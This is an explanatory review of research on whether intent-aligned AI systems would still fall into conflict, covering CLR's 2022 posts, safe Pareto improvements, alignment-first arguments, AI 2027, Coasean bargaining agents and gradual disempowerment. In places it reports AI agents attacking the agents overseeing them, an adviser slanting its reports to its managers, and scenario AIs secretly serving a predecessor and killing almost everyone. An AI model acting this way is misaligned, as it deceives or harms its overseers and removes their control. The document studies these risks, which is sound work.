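Later work has widened the field from the skills of individual agents to the behaviour of large groups. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the failures of such groups into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination can happen even when everyone wants the same thing, as when two self-driving cars that have never encountered each other choose incompatible ways to avoid a crash. The race between Alder and Birch is an example of conflict, and if they fixed prices, that would be collusion. Anyone who wants AI systems to cooperate therefore has to specify who should cooperate with whom, since reducing conflict between the companies may help them collude against their customers.

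The work also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely. Two of them, unequal information and problems of commitment and trust, closely match what Dafoe's team had asked individual agents to overcome. The other five are network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, security in systems of many agents, and agency that emerges from a group. Making an agent better at negotiating doesn't obviously help with these. Selection pressure, for instance, drives Critch's Production Web, where firms that automate more thoroughly displace firms that don't. In one case study, AI agents attacked the agents overseeing them without being prompted to. That failure involves both loyalty and interaction, so the two can't always be studied separately.

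*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) goes further and questions whether the single AI system is the right thing to align. Its central hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, each below human level overall, whose skills complement one another. The agents might form something like a fully automated company, or they might only trade, with prices carrying information between them as in financial markets. Either way, the group could do things that none of its members could do alone.

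This makes the first step of the sufficiency claim hard to state. People can at least ask whether an automated company serves its owners, but a market has no principal. Each agent in a market could faithfully serve its own customer while the market as a whole acquired abilities that no customer had asked for and no developer had tested. Christiano might answer with the second step of the claim, that the customers' loyal agents would notice and warn them. But an agent that sees only its own trades may struggle to notice the combined effect of a million trades.

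The patchwork hypothesis is a claim about what comes first, and a single general system could come first instead. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the patchwork idea, argues that this wouldn't remove the difficulty, because such a system would still have to deal with weaker agents, institutions and people. It argues that verifying each agent separately doesn't ensure that the whole system is safe, and proposes monitoring the network for general abilities that emerge from the agents' interaction. Someone would have to run that monitoring and have the authority to act on it, and the companies whose agents trade in the network and their governments would have to agree on who.

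## When intent alignment does and does not prevent conflict

In three connected posts from 2022, Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni asked when intent-aligned AI systems would still fight, and whether technical work on conflict between AGIs would achieve anything that work on alignment and general ability wouldn't. They concluded that it could only if AGIs sometimes fail to avoid conflict that is costly for them, and intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing such conflict.

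### Conflict that no overseer would have approved

The claim named "Intent Alignment isn't Sufficient" is that intent alignment, together with the abilities that intent-aligned systems would very probably have, isn't enough to avoid unendorsed conflict. Including those abilities makes the claim harder to prove, because it has to be true of the intent-aligned systems that developers would actually build, and an example of a loyal but incompetent system can't establish that.

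A conflict is unendorsed if it results from decisions that none of the AIs' principals would approve after proper reflection. The third post, Center on Long-Term Risk's fullest treatment of alignment and conflict, makes this more precise. For a human principal H and an AI agent A, a conflict is unendorsed if H, reflecting when H deployed A, would not have approved of it. The definition uses H's judgment at deployment because H may have changed or died by the time of the conflict.

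The definition leaves out wars that leaders want. If a government orders its AI to attack a neighbour for no good reason, the authors regard the problem as one of human motives, which neither alignment work nor technical work on cooperation is meant to solve. The definition also seems to leave out the original race between Alder and Birch. Each company's managers could understand everything about the race and still endorse their decision to skip the tests, because they have no treaty to rely on. The sufficiency claim is about good collective outcomes, so it can fail in these cases even if "Intent Alignment isn't Sufficient" is false.

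Intent-aligned AIs end up in conflict their overseers would not endorse only if two things go wrong. First, an AI lacks an ability it needs to cooperate or misunderstands what its overseer wants from cooperation. Second, consulting the overseer fails to prevent the conflict. Suppose the first failure occurs in 20 per cent of dangerous disputes and consultation catches it 95 per cent of the time. Then only 1 per cent of the disputes end in such conflict. But if the first failure also disables consultation, the share could be close to 20 per cent.

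### When proof and promises are enough

Clifton and colleagues give what they believe is a complete list of the causes of conflict between rational agents. Agents can remove some of these causes if they can prove private facts about themselves and make binding promises.

In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 10 points, a war would cost each country 3. Suppose the first country must make a single offer without knowing whether the second is strong or weak. A strong opponent would win 80 per cent of the time, making war worth 5 points to it, and a weak one would win 40 per cent of the time, making war worth 1. An offer of just over 5 satisfies either type and leaves the first country with almost 5. An offer of just over 1 leaves it with almost 9 if the opponent is weak, but leads to war if the opponent is strong, which is worth −1 to the first country. The low offer is better on average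 for the first country whenever the chance of facing a strong opponent is below 40 per cent. If that chance is 20 per cent, a rational first country makes the low offer and accepts a one-in-five risk of war.

If a strong opponent can prove its strength, the first country offers it just over 5. A weak opponent can't produce such proof, so the first country infers from its silence that it is weak and makes it the low offer. Disclosure prevents war in this example, although the weak country might have preferred that nobody could prove anything.

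Countries need a binding promise to avoid war when the balance of power between them is about to change. Suppose one country would win a war 60 per cent of the time today but 90 per cent of the time next year. If the other country waits, its threat to fight will no longer be credible, and it may end up with nothing. Fighting today is worth 1 point to it, so it fights. Both countries would be better off if the rising one could commit to keeping 8 points next year and leaving 2 for the other.

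Clifton and colleagues see two barriers to removing conflict in these ways. Adopting the technology for disclosure and commitment may be strategically risky early in a period when several powerful AIs are emerging. For example, an AI that lets a rival inspect it may reveal the lowest offer it would accept. There are also basic computational limits on proving what a complicated program will do.

Other conflicts would remain even if these barriers disappeared. One cause is miscoordination. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written on behalf of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), gives an example in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may bind their successors before finding out that the demands are incompatible, so the ability to commit helps cause the conflict.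 Each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the other had made an incompatible one, but it might fear that a rival that knew this would demand more.

The remaining cause is a preference for conflict, such as spite. Suppose each side in the territorial dispute would give up *s* points of its own to take one point from the other. If *s* is below 1, some division of the territory is still better for both than war. If *s* is above 1, no division is better for both, so war isn't wasteful by their own standards, however much it harms everyone else. Spite that an AI picked up in training against its principal's wishes would be a failure of intent alignment, so this cause matters less for loyal systems.

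The opposing view, which Allan Dafoe has called the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, is that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. Tests of language models so far don't show cooperation rising steadily with ability. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because an AI loyal to one party should defect in such a game when the parties have no binding agreement.

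An experiment from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, tested cooperation without a dilemma. Agents lost nothing by helping each other, and all were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what today's systems can do, but it shows that a more capable model can be worse at cooperating even when the agents' interests do not conflict.

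### Three ways for loyal systems to fight anyway

A loyal AI should try to find out what its overseers want, and should ask before doing anything irreversible. The 2022 sequence therefore looks for situations where asking doesn't help. It acknowledges that it gives few concrete examples, so the examples below are imagined.

**Locked-in architecture.** Alder trains its adviser with a fast method that makes the adviser's reasoning impossible for outsiders to check. Two years later, both companies want a joint pause. Alder's adviser understands this and gets the managers' enthusiastic approval. But Birch can't verify that the adviser will keep the deal, and a version that Birch could inspect would take longer to build than the race will last. The managers' approval came too late to help, because the mistake was in the choice of design. A wise adviser might have warned against that design, but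 the managers had to choose a design before they had the adviser.

**Corrupted preferences.** Alder's managers ask their adviser to warn them early of any misconduct by Birch. The adviser reports every suspicious sign and few of the reassuring ones. After a year, the managers are convinced that Birch would cheat on any treaty, and when the adviser asks whether to accept one, they tell it to refuse. The adviser never meant to change their minds about Birch, and it is doing what they now want. But when they deployed it, the managers would have been appalled by this outcome, which is why the definition of unendorsed conflict refers to H at the time of deployment.

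This route is the hardest to identify. If Birch really is a cheat, the managers have learned something, and their distrust is justified. Clifton and colleagues concede that it is vague to ask what people would endorse after an appropriate process of reflection. They try to rely on cases where the answer is obvious, but the managers' case is obvious only to someone who knows what the adviser left out.

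**Overseers who can't answer.** A government's AI has learned what its leaders want from records of their past negotiations. The leaders often made the fixed-pie error of assuming that whatever one side gains, the other must lose. The AI therefore believes that they would rather keep fighting than accept a settlement that benefits the enemy. In peacetime, the AI could correct this belief by asking them one question. But an attack kills the leaders or cuts them off, and the AI keeps refusing settlements that they would have welcomed.

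The leaders in this example were wrong about the dispute itself, but an AI can also misunderstand how its leaders would want to think a dispute through. The third post separates these "meta-preferences" about how to reason from preferences about particular outcomes, such as how bad a war would be. An AI might know exactly how much its leaders value a territory without knowing whether they would want to consider an enemy's threat calmly for a month or reject it at once on principle.

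The three routes make a good case against the strong form of the sufficiency claim. They don't show how often such conflicts would happen, so the middle form could still be true. According to the paper, disagreements about this work are mostly about likelihood and scale, not about whether the work could make a difference, and its map of possibilities is an early step in a longer project.

### The Flash War exchange

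The last route resembles a version of the Flash War that a commenter described to Shulman in 2021, in which loyal but mediocre military AIs persuade their leaders to make hair-trigger threats. The leaders have delegated to these systems because they mistakenly think the systems are excellent at warfare. Once the threats are triggered, the fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene. The AIs remain unsure how determined the other side is, so they keep fighting until humanity dies out or can't recover.

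Shulman objected that leaders wouldn't delegate so much to such incompetent systems, and that competent ones would forecast the danger. The commenter replied that leaders may misjudge what their systems are good at. They might see a system outperform people in many other fields and wrongly infer that it is better at this one too. Competition would make them more eager to deploy it before testing it properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The commenter added that if leaders do judge their systems correctly, this may be thanks to successful research on cooperative AI, which could supply the simulations and transparency tools they need. Leaders might also be able to take back control but choose not to, for fear that hesitating in the middle of a war would leave them at a decisive disadvantage.

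Shulman's argument is strong when a system bargains badly but forecasts well, because a loyal system of that kind would warn its leaders that its threats were dangerous. The conflict scenario requires a system that is bad at both and fails to detect this. That is less far-fetched for war than for most subjects, because there are few past cases to test a forecaster on. Suppose one adviser puts the risk of war in each crisis at 1 per cent and another puts it at 5 per cent. The chance that the next 20 crises all pass peacefully is 82 per cent on the first estimate and 36 per cent on the second. Twenty peaceful crises would therefore favour the first estimate by little more than two to one, so leaders would have some reason to trust the first adviser but could easily be wrong.

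### Comparing cooperation work with alignment work

Even if loyal systems can fight, it may be better to spend the next year of research on making systems loyal. It may also be possible to reduce conflict among systems that aren't loyal, as the sequence's companion claim, "Intent Alignment isn't Necessary", suggests. The third post, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AI security systems trained side by side, where developers repeatedly keep the one with the higher score. Either system can win by lowering the other's score, so training may teach both to harm rivals. Developers can remove this pressure by no longer rewarding the systems competitively, even if they don't know what other goals the systems are acquiring.

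The method has to work early, before a system starts behaving well only to get good scores. It could still matter for outcomes worse than extinction, such as wars in which misaligned AIs threaten or torture beings their enemies care about.

Soto (2024), in *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions*, built a model to compare these kinds of work, largely reproducing unpublished work by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook. Each powerful agent either has roughly our values (V) or doesn't (¬V), and is either cooperative (C) or not (¬C). The model considers three uses of effort:

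- *a*(V) raises the chance that agents have our values.
- *a*(C|V) makes agents with our values better at cooperating.
- *a*(C|¬V) makes agents without our values better at cooperating.

Total utility *U* lies between two extremes. *U*(B) is the value of a world where bargaining goes as well as possible for agents with our values, *U*(¬B) is the value of a world where it goes as badly as possible, and *b* measures how well bargaining goes between the two, so that

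*U* = *b* · *U*(B) + (1 − *b*) · *U*(¬B).

Other variables include *F*(V), the share of agents with our values; *p*(V), the chance that our own AI has them; and *F*(I), the share of all resources held by the one agent our work affects. The model then estimates how much a little more of each kind of effort would raise *U*.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. Suppose a future with aligned AI is worth 100 if bargaining succeeds and 0 if it fails. A future with misaligned AI is worth 0 if bargaining succeeds and −50 if it fails, because the fighting is worse than extinction. Bargaining succeeds 90 per cent of the time with aligned AI and 70 per cent with misaligned AI, and alignment has a 50 per cent chance of success. An aligned future is then worth 90 on average and a misaligned one −15. Raising the probability of alignment by one percentage point therefore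 adds a hundredth of the difference, or 1.05. The table shows the gain from adding one percentage point to each probability, first with these numbers and then with two changes to them.

| Assumptions | Alignment | Cooperation if aligned | Cooperation if misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Misaligned conflict costs 200 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Misaligned conflict costs 200, alignment 10% likely | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.80 |

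In the top row, alignment isn't sufficient, since one in ten aligned futures ends in failed bargaining, but a point of alignment is still worth about twice as much as a point of cooperation between aligned systems. In the bottom row, the best use of effort is to make misaligned systems less likely to fight. The table assumes that every point is equally hard to gain. If the effort needed for one point of alignment could instead produce three points of cooperation between aligned systems, working on cooperation would be more valuable in the top row, by 1.50 to 1.05. But this would hold only for a while, because the success rate of cooperation between aligned systems can rise by at most ten points.

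A follow-up by Soto extends the model to civilisations elsewhere in the universe. If researchers there reason much as we do, our decision to work on cooperation is evidence that they will do the same, which makes that work more valuable. The result depends on the share of civilisations that have our values. Under Soto's assumptions, this is about 5.3 per cent if 5 per cent of AGIs have our values and each civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of aligning its AGI. The result also depends on how closely distant civilisations' decisions match ours, which is a larger difficulty because nobody can measure it.

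### Making the fights less destructive

Much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's recent work on conflict concerns what to do when bargaining has failed. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the way agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. One example is the surrogate goal described earlier, in which an extortionist burns a worthless painting instead of something Alder values. Another is to bargain as before, but agree in advance to settle any failed talks with a simulated war, as in the territorial dispute.

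The agenda describes a case with more at stake. Two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor, and they submit their strategies as programs to a central server. One demands 50 per cent and the other 80, so their demands are incompatible, and the second AI's program responds to failure by triggering a doomsday device. Each AI could instead submit a "renegotiation program", which makes the same demand but proposes a less destructive outcome if the talks fail and the other side has submitted one too. In this case, that outcome is a struggle for control without doomsday devices, which leaves something for the winner.

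DiGiovanni argues that this approach is unusually robust because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair, which even very capable negotiators might not manage. It also doesn't change bargaining power, since neither side asks for more or less than before. The approach addresses miscoordination, the cause of conflict that disclosure and commitment alone couldn't remove. It doesn't address corrupted preferences, which would give the AIs the wrong initial demands.

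Replacing real war with simulated war can also encourage recklessness. Suppose an AI can demand 5 points, which its rival will certainly accept, or 6, which its rival may refuse. If refusal leads to a real war worth 1 point to the AI, the larger demand is the better choice only when the chance of refusal is below 20 per cent. If refusal leads to a simulated war worth 4 points, the larger demand is better up to 50 per cent. A rival who foresees this may refuse to take part in the arrangement.

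DiGiovanni therefore looks for conditions under which a rival could safely join. One is that an agent's demand should be the same as if the rival hadn't joined. Another, which looks stricter, is that the demand should be the same as if the agent had known beforehand that the rival wouldn't join. An AI that demands 60 per cent whether or not its rival joins, but would have demanded 50 per cent had it known the rival would stay out, meets only the first. Researchers haven't settled which condition is needed. In 2024, DiGiovanni and others found conditions under which each agent would choose the same improvement for its own reasons, but they assumed that agents commit at the same time and can verify what their rivals would have done in other circumstances.

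Sceptics have questioned whether the method is needed. One objection in the discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda is that rivals have no reason to threaten an AI known never to give in to threats. The reply was that a rival might have committed to a threat earlier, when it still expected the AI to follow some other policy. That seems right, since a reputation deters only rivals who learn of it before they commit. Another reader asked for concrete scenarios in which the method would help, and the case for it is still mostly theoretical.

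DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. This concedes a lot to people who think capable, loyal systems will solve these problems themselves. He still worries that early AIs or their developers will rule out these improvements by mistake, for instance through hasty commitments. His informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background material, and his team plans to test this properly.

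His example of such a mistake is a sensible safety rule. Developers worried about misalignment might forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal to limit damage from further threats, because nobody would be left to approve it. The developers could have preserved this option at little risk by allowing surrogate goals when no human can be reached.

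## The claim as a plan: solve alignment first, then let AI help with the rest

DiGiovanni worries about mistakes that developers could make before AI is capable enough to correct them. Others worry more about wasted effort. If loyal AI will soon be better than people at designing treaties and inspections, then people who work on these today may be spending time on work that AI will later do much faster. This reasoning turns the sufficiency claim from a prediction into advice to solve alignment first.

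### The case for waiting

The alignment-first plan rests on this argument:

- If superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) is badly misaligned, it will take over, and no other problem will matter.
- If it is aligned, it will be much better than people at solving the remaining problems, including how to get rivals to cooperate.
- Its help will arrive in time, and the people in charge will use it.
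- So work on the other problems now achieves little, and researchers should concentrate on alignment.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise a version of this plan as an objection to their own paper, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The plan doesn't require the strong form of the sufficiency claim, because someone can expect many coordination failures among intent-aligned AI systems and still think that nothing people do today will prevent them. Shulman reasoned similarly in 2021, when he doubted the value of current technical research on cooperation among machines.

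A small calculation shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose one research team would need 20 years to design a good inspection scheme for Alder and Birch, and a loyal AI that works 100 times as fast will arrive in three years. If the team starts now, it does three years of the work and the AI does the other 17 in about 62 days. If the team does nothing, the AI needs 73 days, so three years of human labour bring the scheme forward by 11 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for drug discovery, where AI would soon far exceed the results of a bigger manual search today.

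The answer changes when part of the job takes a fixed time. Suppose inspections also need a new law, and a parliament takes two years to pass one however good its advisers are. If the parliament starts now, the law will be ready when the AI arrives, and inspections can begin 73 days later. If everyone waits for the AI, inspections will begin about two years after it arrives, and Alder and Birch may have finished their race by then. The plan therefore works best for purely intellectual work without a deadline, and worst for agreements among people.

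### What happens if loyal AI spreads

Seth Herd grants the plan its hardest step. His 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* starts from a world in which developers have solved alignment, and he still expects trouble:

1. Developers will probably use their success to build AI that follows the orders of whoever holds it.
2. The first holders probably won't use it to stop everybody else from building the same thing. Such a "pivotal act" would be dangerous or bloody, and they may not have the nerve.
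3. AI that can improve itself therefore spreads to more and more holders.
4. Eventually one of them orders an AI to hide, grow stronger and take over. The others can foresee this, which gives each of them a reason to strike first.

Loyalty makes the last step worse, because an intent-aligned AI would give its holder an honest estimate of the risks but would still help if the holder wanted to attack.

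One commenter thought Herd had assumed that the public would barely react. If AI improved gradually, the commenter argued, it would transform jobs, politics and the internet long before anyone could use it to conquer the world, and public opinion would shift enough to change what governments were willing to do. Herd answered that his argument assumed only that people make poor decisions, as they constantly do, and would hold even if the public were paying attention. This seems right but incomplete. Alder's and Birch's managers are paying attention and race anyway, but an alarmed public could also force governments to act, which would change the situation the companies face.

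Another commenter asked what would be new, given that nuclear and biological weapons already favour the attacker and humanity has survived. Herd replied that AI might let an attacker win without being destroyed in return, and that it might spread much more widely than those weapons have. The commenter also argued that limiting AI to a few holders has its own dangers, because people without power have usually fared badly when one party held all of it. He or she added that people have often ignored warnings of catastrophe without suffering one. Herd accepted the point about concentrated power. On the warnings, he replied that some past catastrophes may have been avoided because somebody heeded the warning, and that this time only one or a few well-informed actors need to heed it.

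Herd's revised view is that humanity might survive for a time with only a handful of holders. This gives the alignment-first plan some support, because a government advised by loyal AI could be the well-informed actor he has in mind. But the government would have to stop the spread while there were still few holders, and that period may be short. A government that hadn't considered beforehand what it wants would spend part of that time deciding.

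### What can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to do research so quickly that a century of technological progress could happen within a few years. They call the hard-to-reverse decisions that would follow "grand challenges", such as how to control new weapons, how to divide resources in space and what legal rights to give digital beings. They agree that aligned superintelligence could help with many of these, but give several reasons not to leave all of them until it exists.

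Some challenges arise before AI is capable enough to help with them. People who want to seize a country could use AI that is well short of superintelligence, and they would find this easier than a rogue AI would, because they start with money, allies and official positions. If they succeed, nobody else can later use a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because they will control it. This case is awkward for the sufficiency claim, since every AI involved may be perfectly loyal.

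Other opportunities close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last important space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Politicians serve terms of several years, so those in power when superintelligence arrives may already be in office.

The most interesting opportunity is a deal that the United States and China could make only while nobody knows which of them will reach superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them.

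Suppose each country values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so extra resources matter less the more it has, and both think the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race. Racing is then worth 0.8 to the United States and 0.2 to China. A guaranteed split of 80 to 20 is worth about 0.89 and 0.45, so both should agree to it. Once the United States has won, though, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is worth 0.89, so it has no reason to offer the deal. If American leaders had put their chances at 90 per cent from the start, they would have rejected an 80 per cent share but accepted 85 per cent.

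The promise also has to bind the winner when the winner is strongest. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making it credible would be very hard, and they hope AI can help. But the best time to sign is before the race is decided, when the technology to make the promise binding may not exist yet.

Finally, people can influence what kind of help they will get from AI. Civil servants who handle sensitive material often can't use the best AI models, and changing the rules takes time. Developers also choose how their systems respond when a politician asks for help with a narrowly selfish scheme. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like advisers that can refuse such requests and challenge their users' opinions. An adviser that refuses isn't doing what its principal wants, so this remedy moves away from intent alignment.

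They think people can mostly defer work on nanotechnology and on technologies that reshape human preferences, because these will probably arrive late, although a few people should learn about them now. They also suggest deliberately postponing some challenges. Countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that they can decide later, with superintelligent help, how to govern other star systems. Even this deferral requires a treaty beforehand.

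None of this shows that alignment should stop being the top priority. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the loss of control to misaligned AI hugely important and still neglected. They object to working only on alignment, and a supporter of the plan could accept nearly all of their exceptions while keeping most researchers on alignment.

### The treaty in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story in which AI systems solve the coordination problem. It has two endings, one in which the leading American company keeps racing and one in which it slows down. In both, the American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to keep the peace, and it matters a great deal who those systems are loyal to.

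In the race ending, neither country's AI is loyal to people. The American system, Agent-5, secretly serves the interests of its predecessor, Agent-4. China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the Americans refuse because they think they are winning. By 2029, after a huge arms build-up, the two AI systems propose replacing themselves with a successor that would help both countries flourish. The governments agree and install it under international monitoring. But the deal is a sham, because the successor, Consensus-1, is a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned systems. In 2030 it kills almost everyone.

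The version of Consensus-1 that puts enforcing the treaty above all later orders appears in the slowdown ending. In that ending, the company shuts down Agent-4 and builds a series of models whose reasoning people can read. The American system that helps design the treaty is aligned with a committee of executives and officials, but the Chinese system is misaligned. So neither ending shows the case the sufficiency claim describes, in which two loyal systems make peace between their principals.

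In December 2027, months before that treaty, diplomats consider a pause, a joint project and an international regulator. Engineers on both sides have been working on ways to verify a deal, but nothing happens, because neither government wants to look weak or fully trusts the verification. By February 2028 the Americans have an aligned system that gives superhuman advice. It sets out three options for the President: do nothing, race to win, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants without risking war. He chooses to race because he prefers to win, even though he has the kind of advice that the adviser argument relies on.

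*AI 2027* is a considered guess that draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, and it aims to predict events, not to recommend them. Its hopeful ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. Still, the two endings show a weakness in treaties that AI systems design. A government that can't tell whether its AI negotiator is loyal can't tell whether it has signed a good treaty or a fatal one. In the race ending, officials supervise the replacement of the old chips, diseases disappear, and most people wrongly conclude that alignment has been solved.

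AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) brings Consensus-1 back in a world where three American companies are within a month of each other. According to one reader's description of the treaty, Consensus-1 limits Agent-4 to 25 per cent of the resources in space and another AI, Deep-2, to 50 per cent. That leaves a quarter for humans to allocate. Another reader thought the scenario was too optimistic in assuming that people would still be in charge once such an enforcer existed. If nobody can overrule Consensus-1, the safety of humanity's quarter depends on how well Consensus-1 was designed.

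### Krier's bargaining agents

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, makes a more ordinary optimistic case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result costs too much, so governments impose blunt rules. Krier thinks personal AI agents, each representing one person, could make these costs very small.

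In his example, a parent whose child has asthma has an agent that charges diesel trucks a high price to enter their street. A delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour. If the street's 200 residents would each accept 5 cents, a truck can enter for 10 dollars. The truck takes the detour if it costs 7 dollars, but pays to enter if the detour costs 15. The agents can make 200 deals for one delivery, which no human negotiator could do.

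The scheme would also solve Critch's pollution problem, in which each of 10,000 residents gains 10 points from driving and does 0.01 points of harm to everybody. If residents have a right to clean air, a driver has to pay the other 9,999 people about 100 points in total, so she leaves the car at home. If people have a right to drive, the others have to pay her to stop. Each would pay about 0.001 points to avoid 0.01 points of harm, but would rather let the others pay, so the agents need a contract that takes effect only if enough people join. Krier recognises that the starting rights decide who ends up richer, and he leaves the choice of those rights to courts and democratic politics.

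Cheap talk doesn't remove every obstacle. Krier expects some people to hold out for absurd prices, so he proposes that homeowners facing a developer pool their agents. Each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, the software makes one offer for the whole group, and every owner receives the same amount. He argues that nobody then gains by exaggerating. But whoever names the highest price sets the payment for everyone. Suppose nine owners would accept $10,000 and the tenth needs $20,000, so that the group asks for $200,000. If the developer would pay up to $300,000, any one of the ten can claim to need $29,000, and every owner then receives that much. A loyal agent has reason to try, and sometimes it will overestimate what the developer can pay and lose a deal that everyone wanted. (Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim, which should restrain them.)

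The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem is general. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and a trade may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade takes place. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible scheme completes a trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's, and it captures about 84 per cent of the available gains. Losing the rest matters more when a deal is meant to prevent a disaster than when it is about a parking space.

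Krier acknowledges that his system still needs a state to enforce the agents' contracts and to stop people nobody can bargain with, such as someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen. Rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power, because no one can enforce a contract against them. Krier hopes that AI auditing and public records of every deal will help deter abuse. Since the system relies on a state with authority over the bargainers, it might help Alder and Birch, and it could give the public a voice in their negotiations. It would do much less for the United States and China, and Krier mentions disputes between states only as something agents might handle one day.

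His agents aren't purely intent-aligned either, because they serve their users within limits set by the law and by the company that provides them. He also doesn't want to solve alignment first, because he doubts it can be solved once and for all. He expects competition to drive out agents that serve their users badly. This is reasonable for agents that argue over thermostats, since their users can notice bad service and switch, but it is less reassuring for the advisers in a race, where one mistake may be final.

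Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more cautious about the economics. They expect AI agents to make it cheaper to search, communicate and sign contracts, but also to create obstacles such as congestion and prices that are harder to compare. They treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. A reader of Krier's essay gave an example from hiring. AI makes it easy to send hundreds of tailored applications, so an application no longer shows that the applicant really wants the job, and matching people to jobs may get harder.

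### Building the tools before superintelligence

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes using near-term AI to build coordination tools, rather than solving coordination by hand or waiting for a superintelligence to do it. The tools include quick facilitation of group decisions, automated negotiation, AI arbitration, finding people who would benefit from working together, controlled sharing of sensitive information, and confidential monitoring. For Alder and Birch, confidential monitoring could mean an AI inspector that reads both companies' records and reports only whether they are keeping the agreement, without revealing trade secrets.

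MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a related arrangement in which each side sends an AI delegate that knows its secrets. The delegates negotiate, then forget everything except the deal. Alder's delegate could explain why Alder needs a late release date without Birch learning the reason. But forgetting protects a delegate that tells the truth and doesn't stop one from lying, so the arrangement works best when the other side can check the secret, as with test results or accounts.

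These tools could also serve people who cooperate for bad reasons, and *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* warns that they are open to abuse. Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability*, a call for research proposals, makes the same point about collusion and manipulation, and asks for safeguards such as agents that monitor one another and checks outside any single party's control. A reader of Forethought's sketches thought the greatest gain would come from intermediaries that rivals could trust to be neutral, because they would allow deals that nobody now attempts. The same reader thought people were underrating the risks. If Birch discovered that Alder's supplier had built the inspector, the inspector would be useless however accurate it was. Rivals would probably need to agree on who builds it before a dispute arises.

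Other proposals would slow the race itself. Rodriguez and Cox summarise "Plan A", a negotiated slowdown that would pause development in the mid-2030s at the level of AI that outperforms top human experts. People would then have a lot of help from AI without having built anything much more capable. Its proposers give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Rodriguez and Cox cite a risk of total catastrophe of roughly 15 per cent even if it does. Those odds explain the appeal of waiting for better negotiators. But the refusals in *AI 2027* come from leaders who think they can win, and better negotiators might not change their minds.

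In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed. They want people to start settling the speed of the race now instead of leaving it for AI to help with later, though a slower race would also leave more time for AI to help with the other problems.

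## When loyal AI leaves people without influence over institutions

The alignment-first plan assumes that people who receive good advice from loyal AI still have the power to act on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this power without any AI disobeying them or trying to take over. David Krueger, a co-author, had earlier written ARCHES with Critch. Kulveit and colleagues also presented the argument at the machine-learning conference ICML, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

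### Why institutions serve people now

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions without trying, because companies, governments and cultures can't run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate control, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. Even brutal regimes have needed people to staff them, and have eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. If AI does the work instead, regimes will no longer be limited by their need for people.

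The paper uses "alignment" to mean how far something satisfies what people want, and applies it to institutions as well as AI systems. An economy full of aligned AI systems could therefore be badly aligned itself.

**The economy.** In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for human labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. So most of what the economy produces is what people choose to buy, largely with money they earned by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to know which sum to do. AI may become better than people at both kinds of task.

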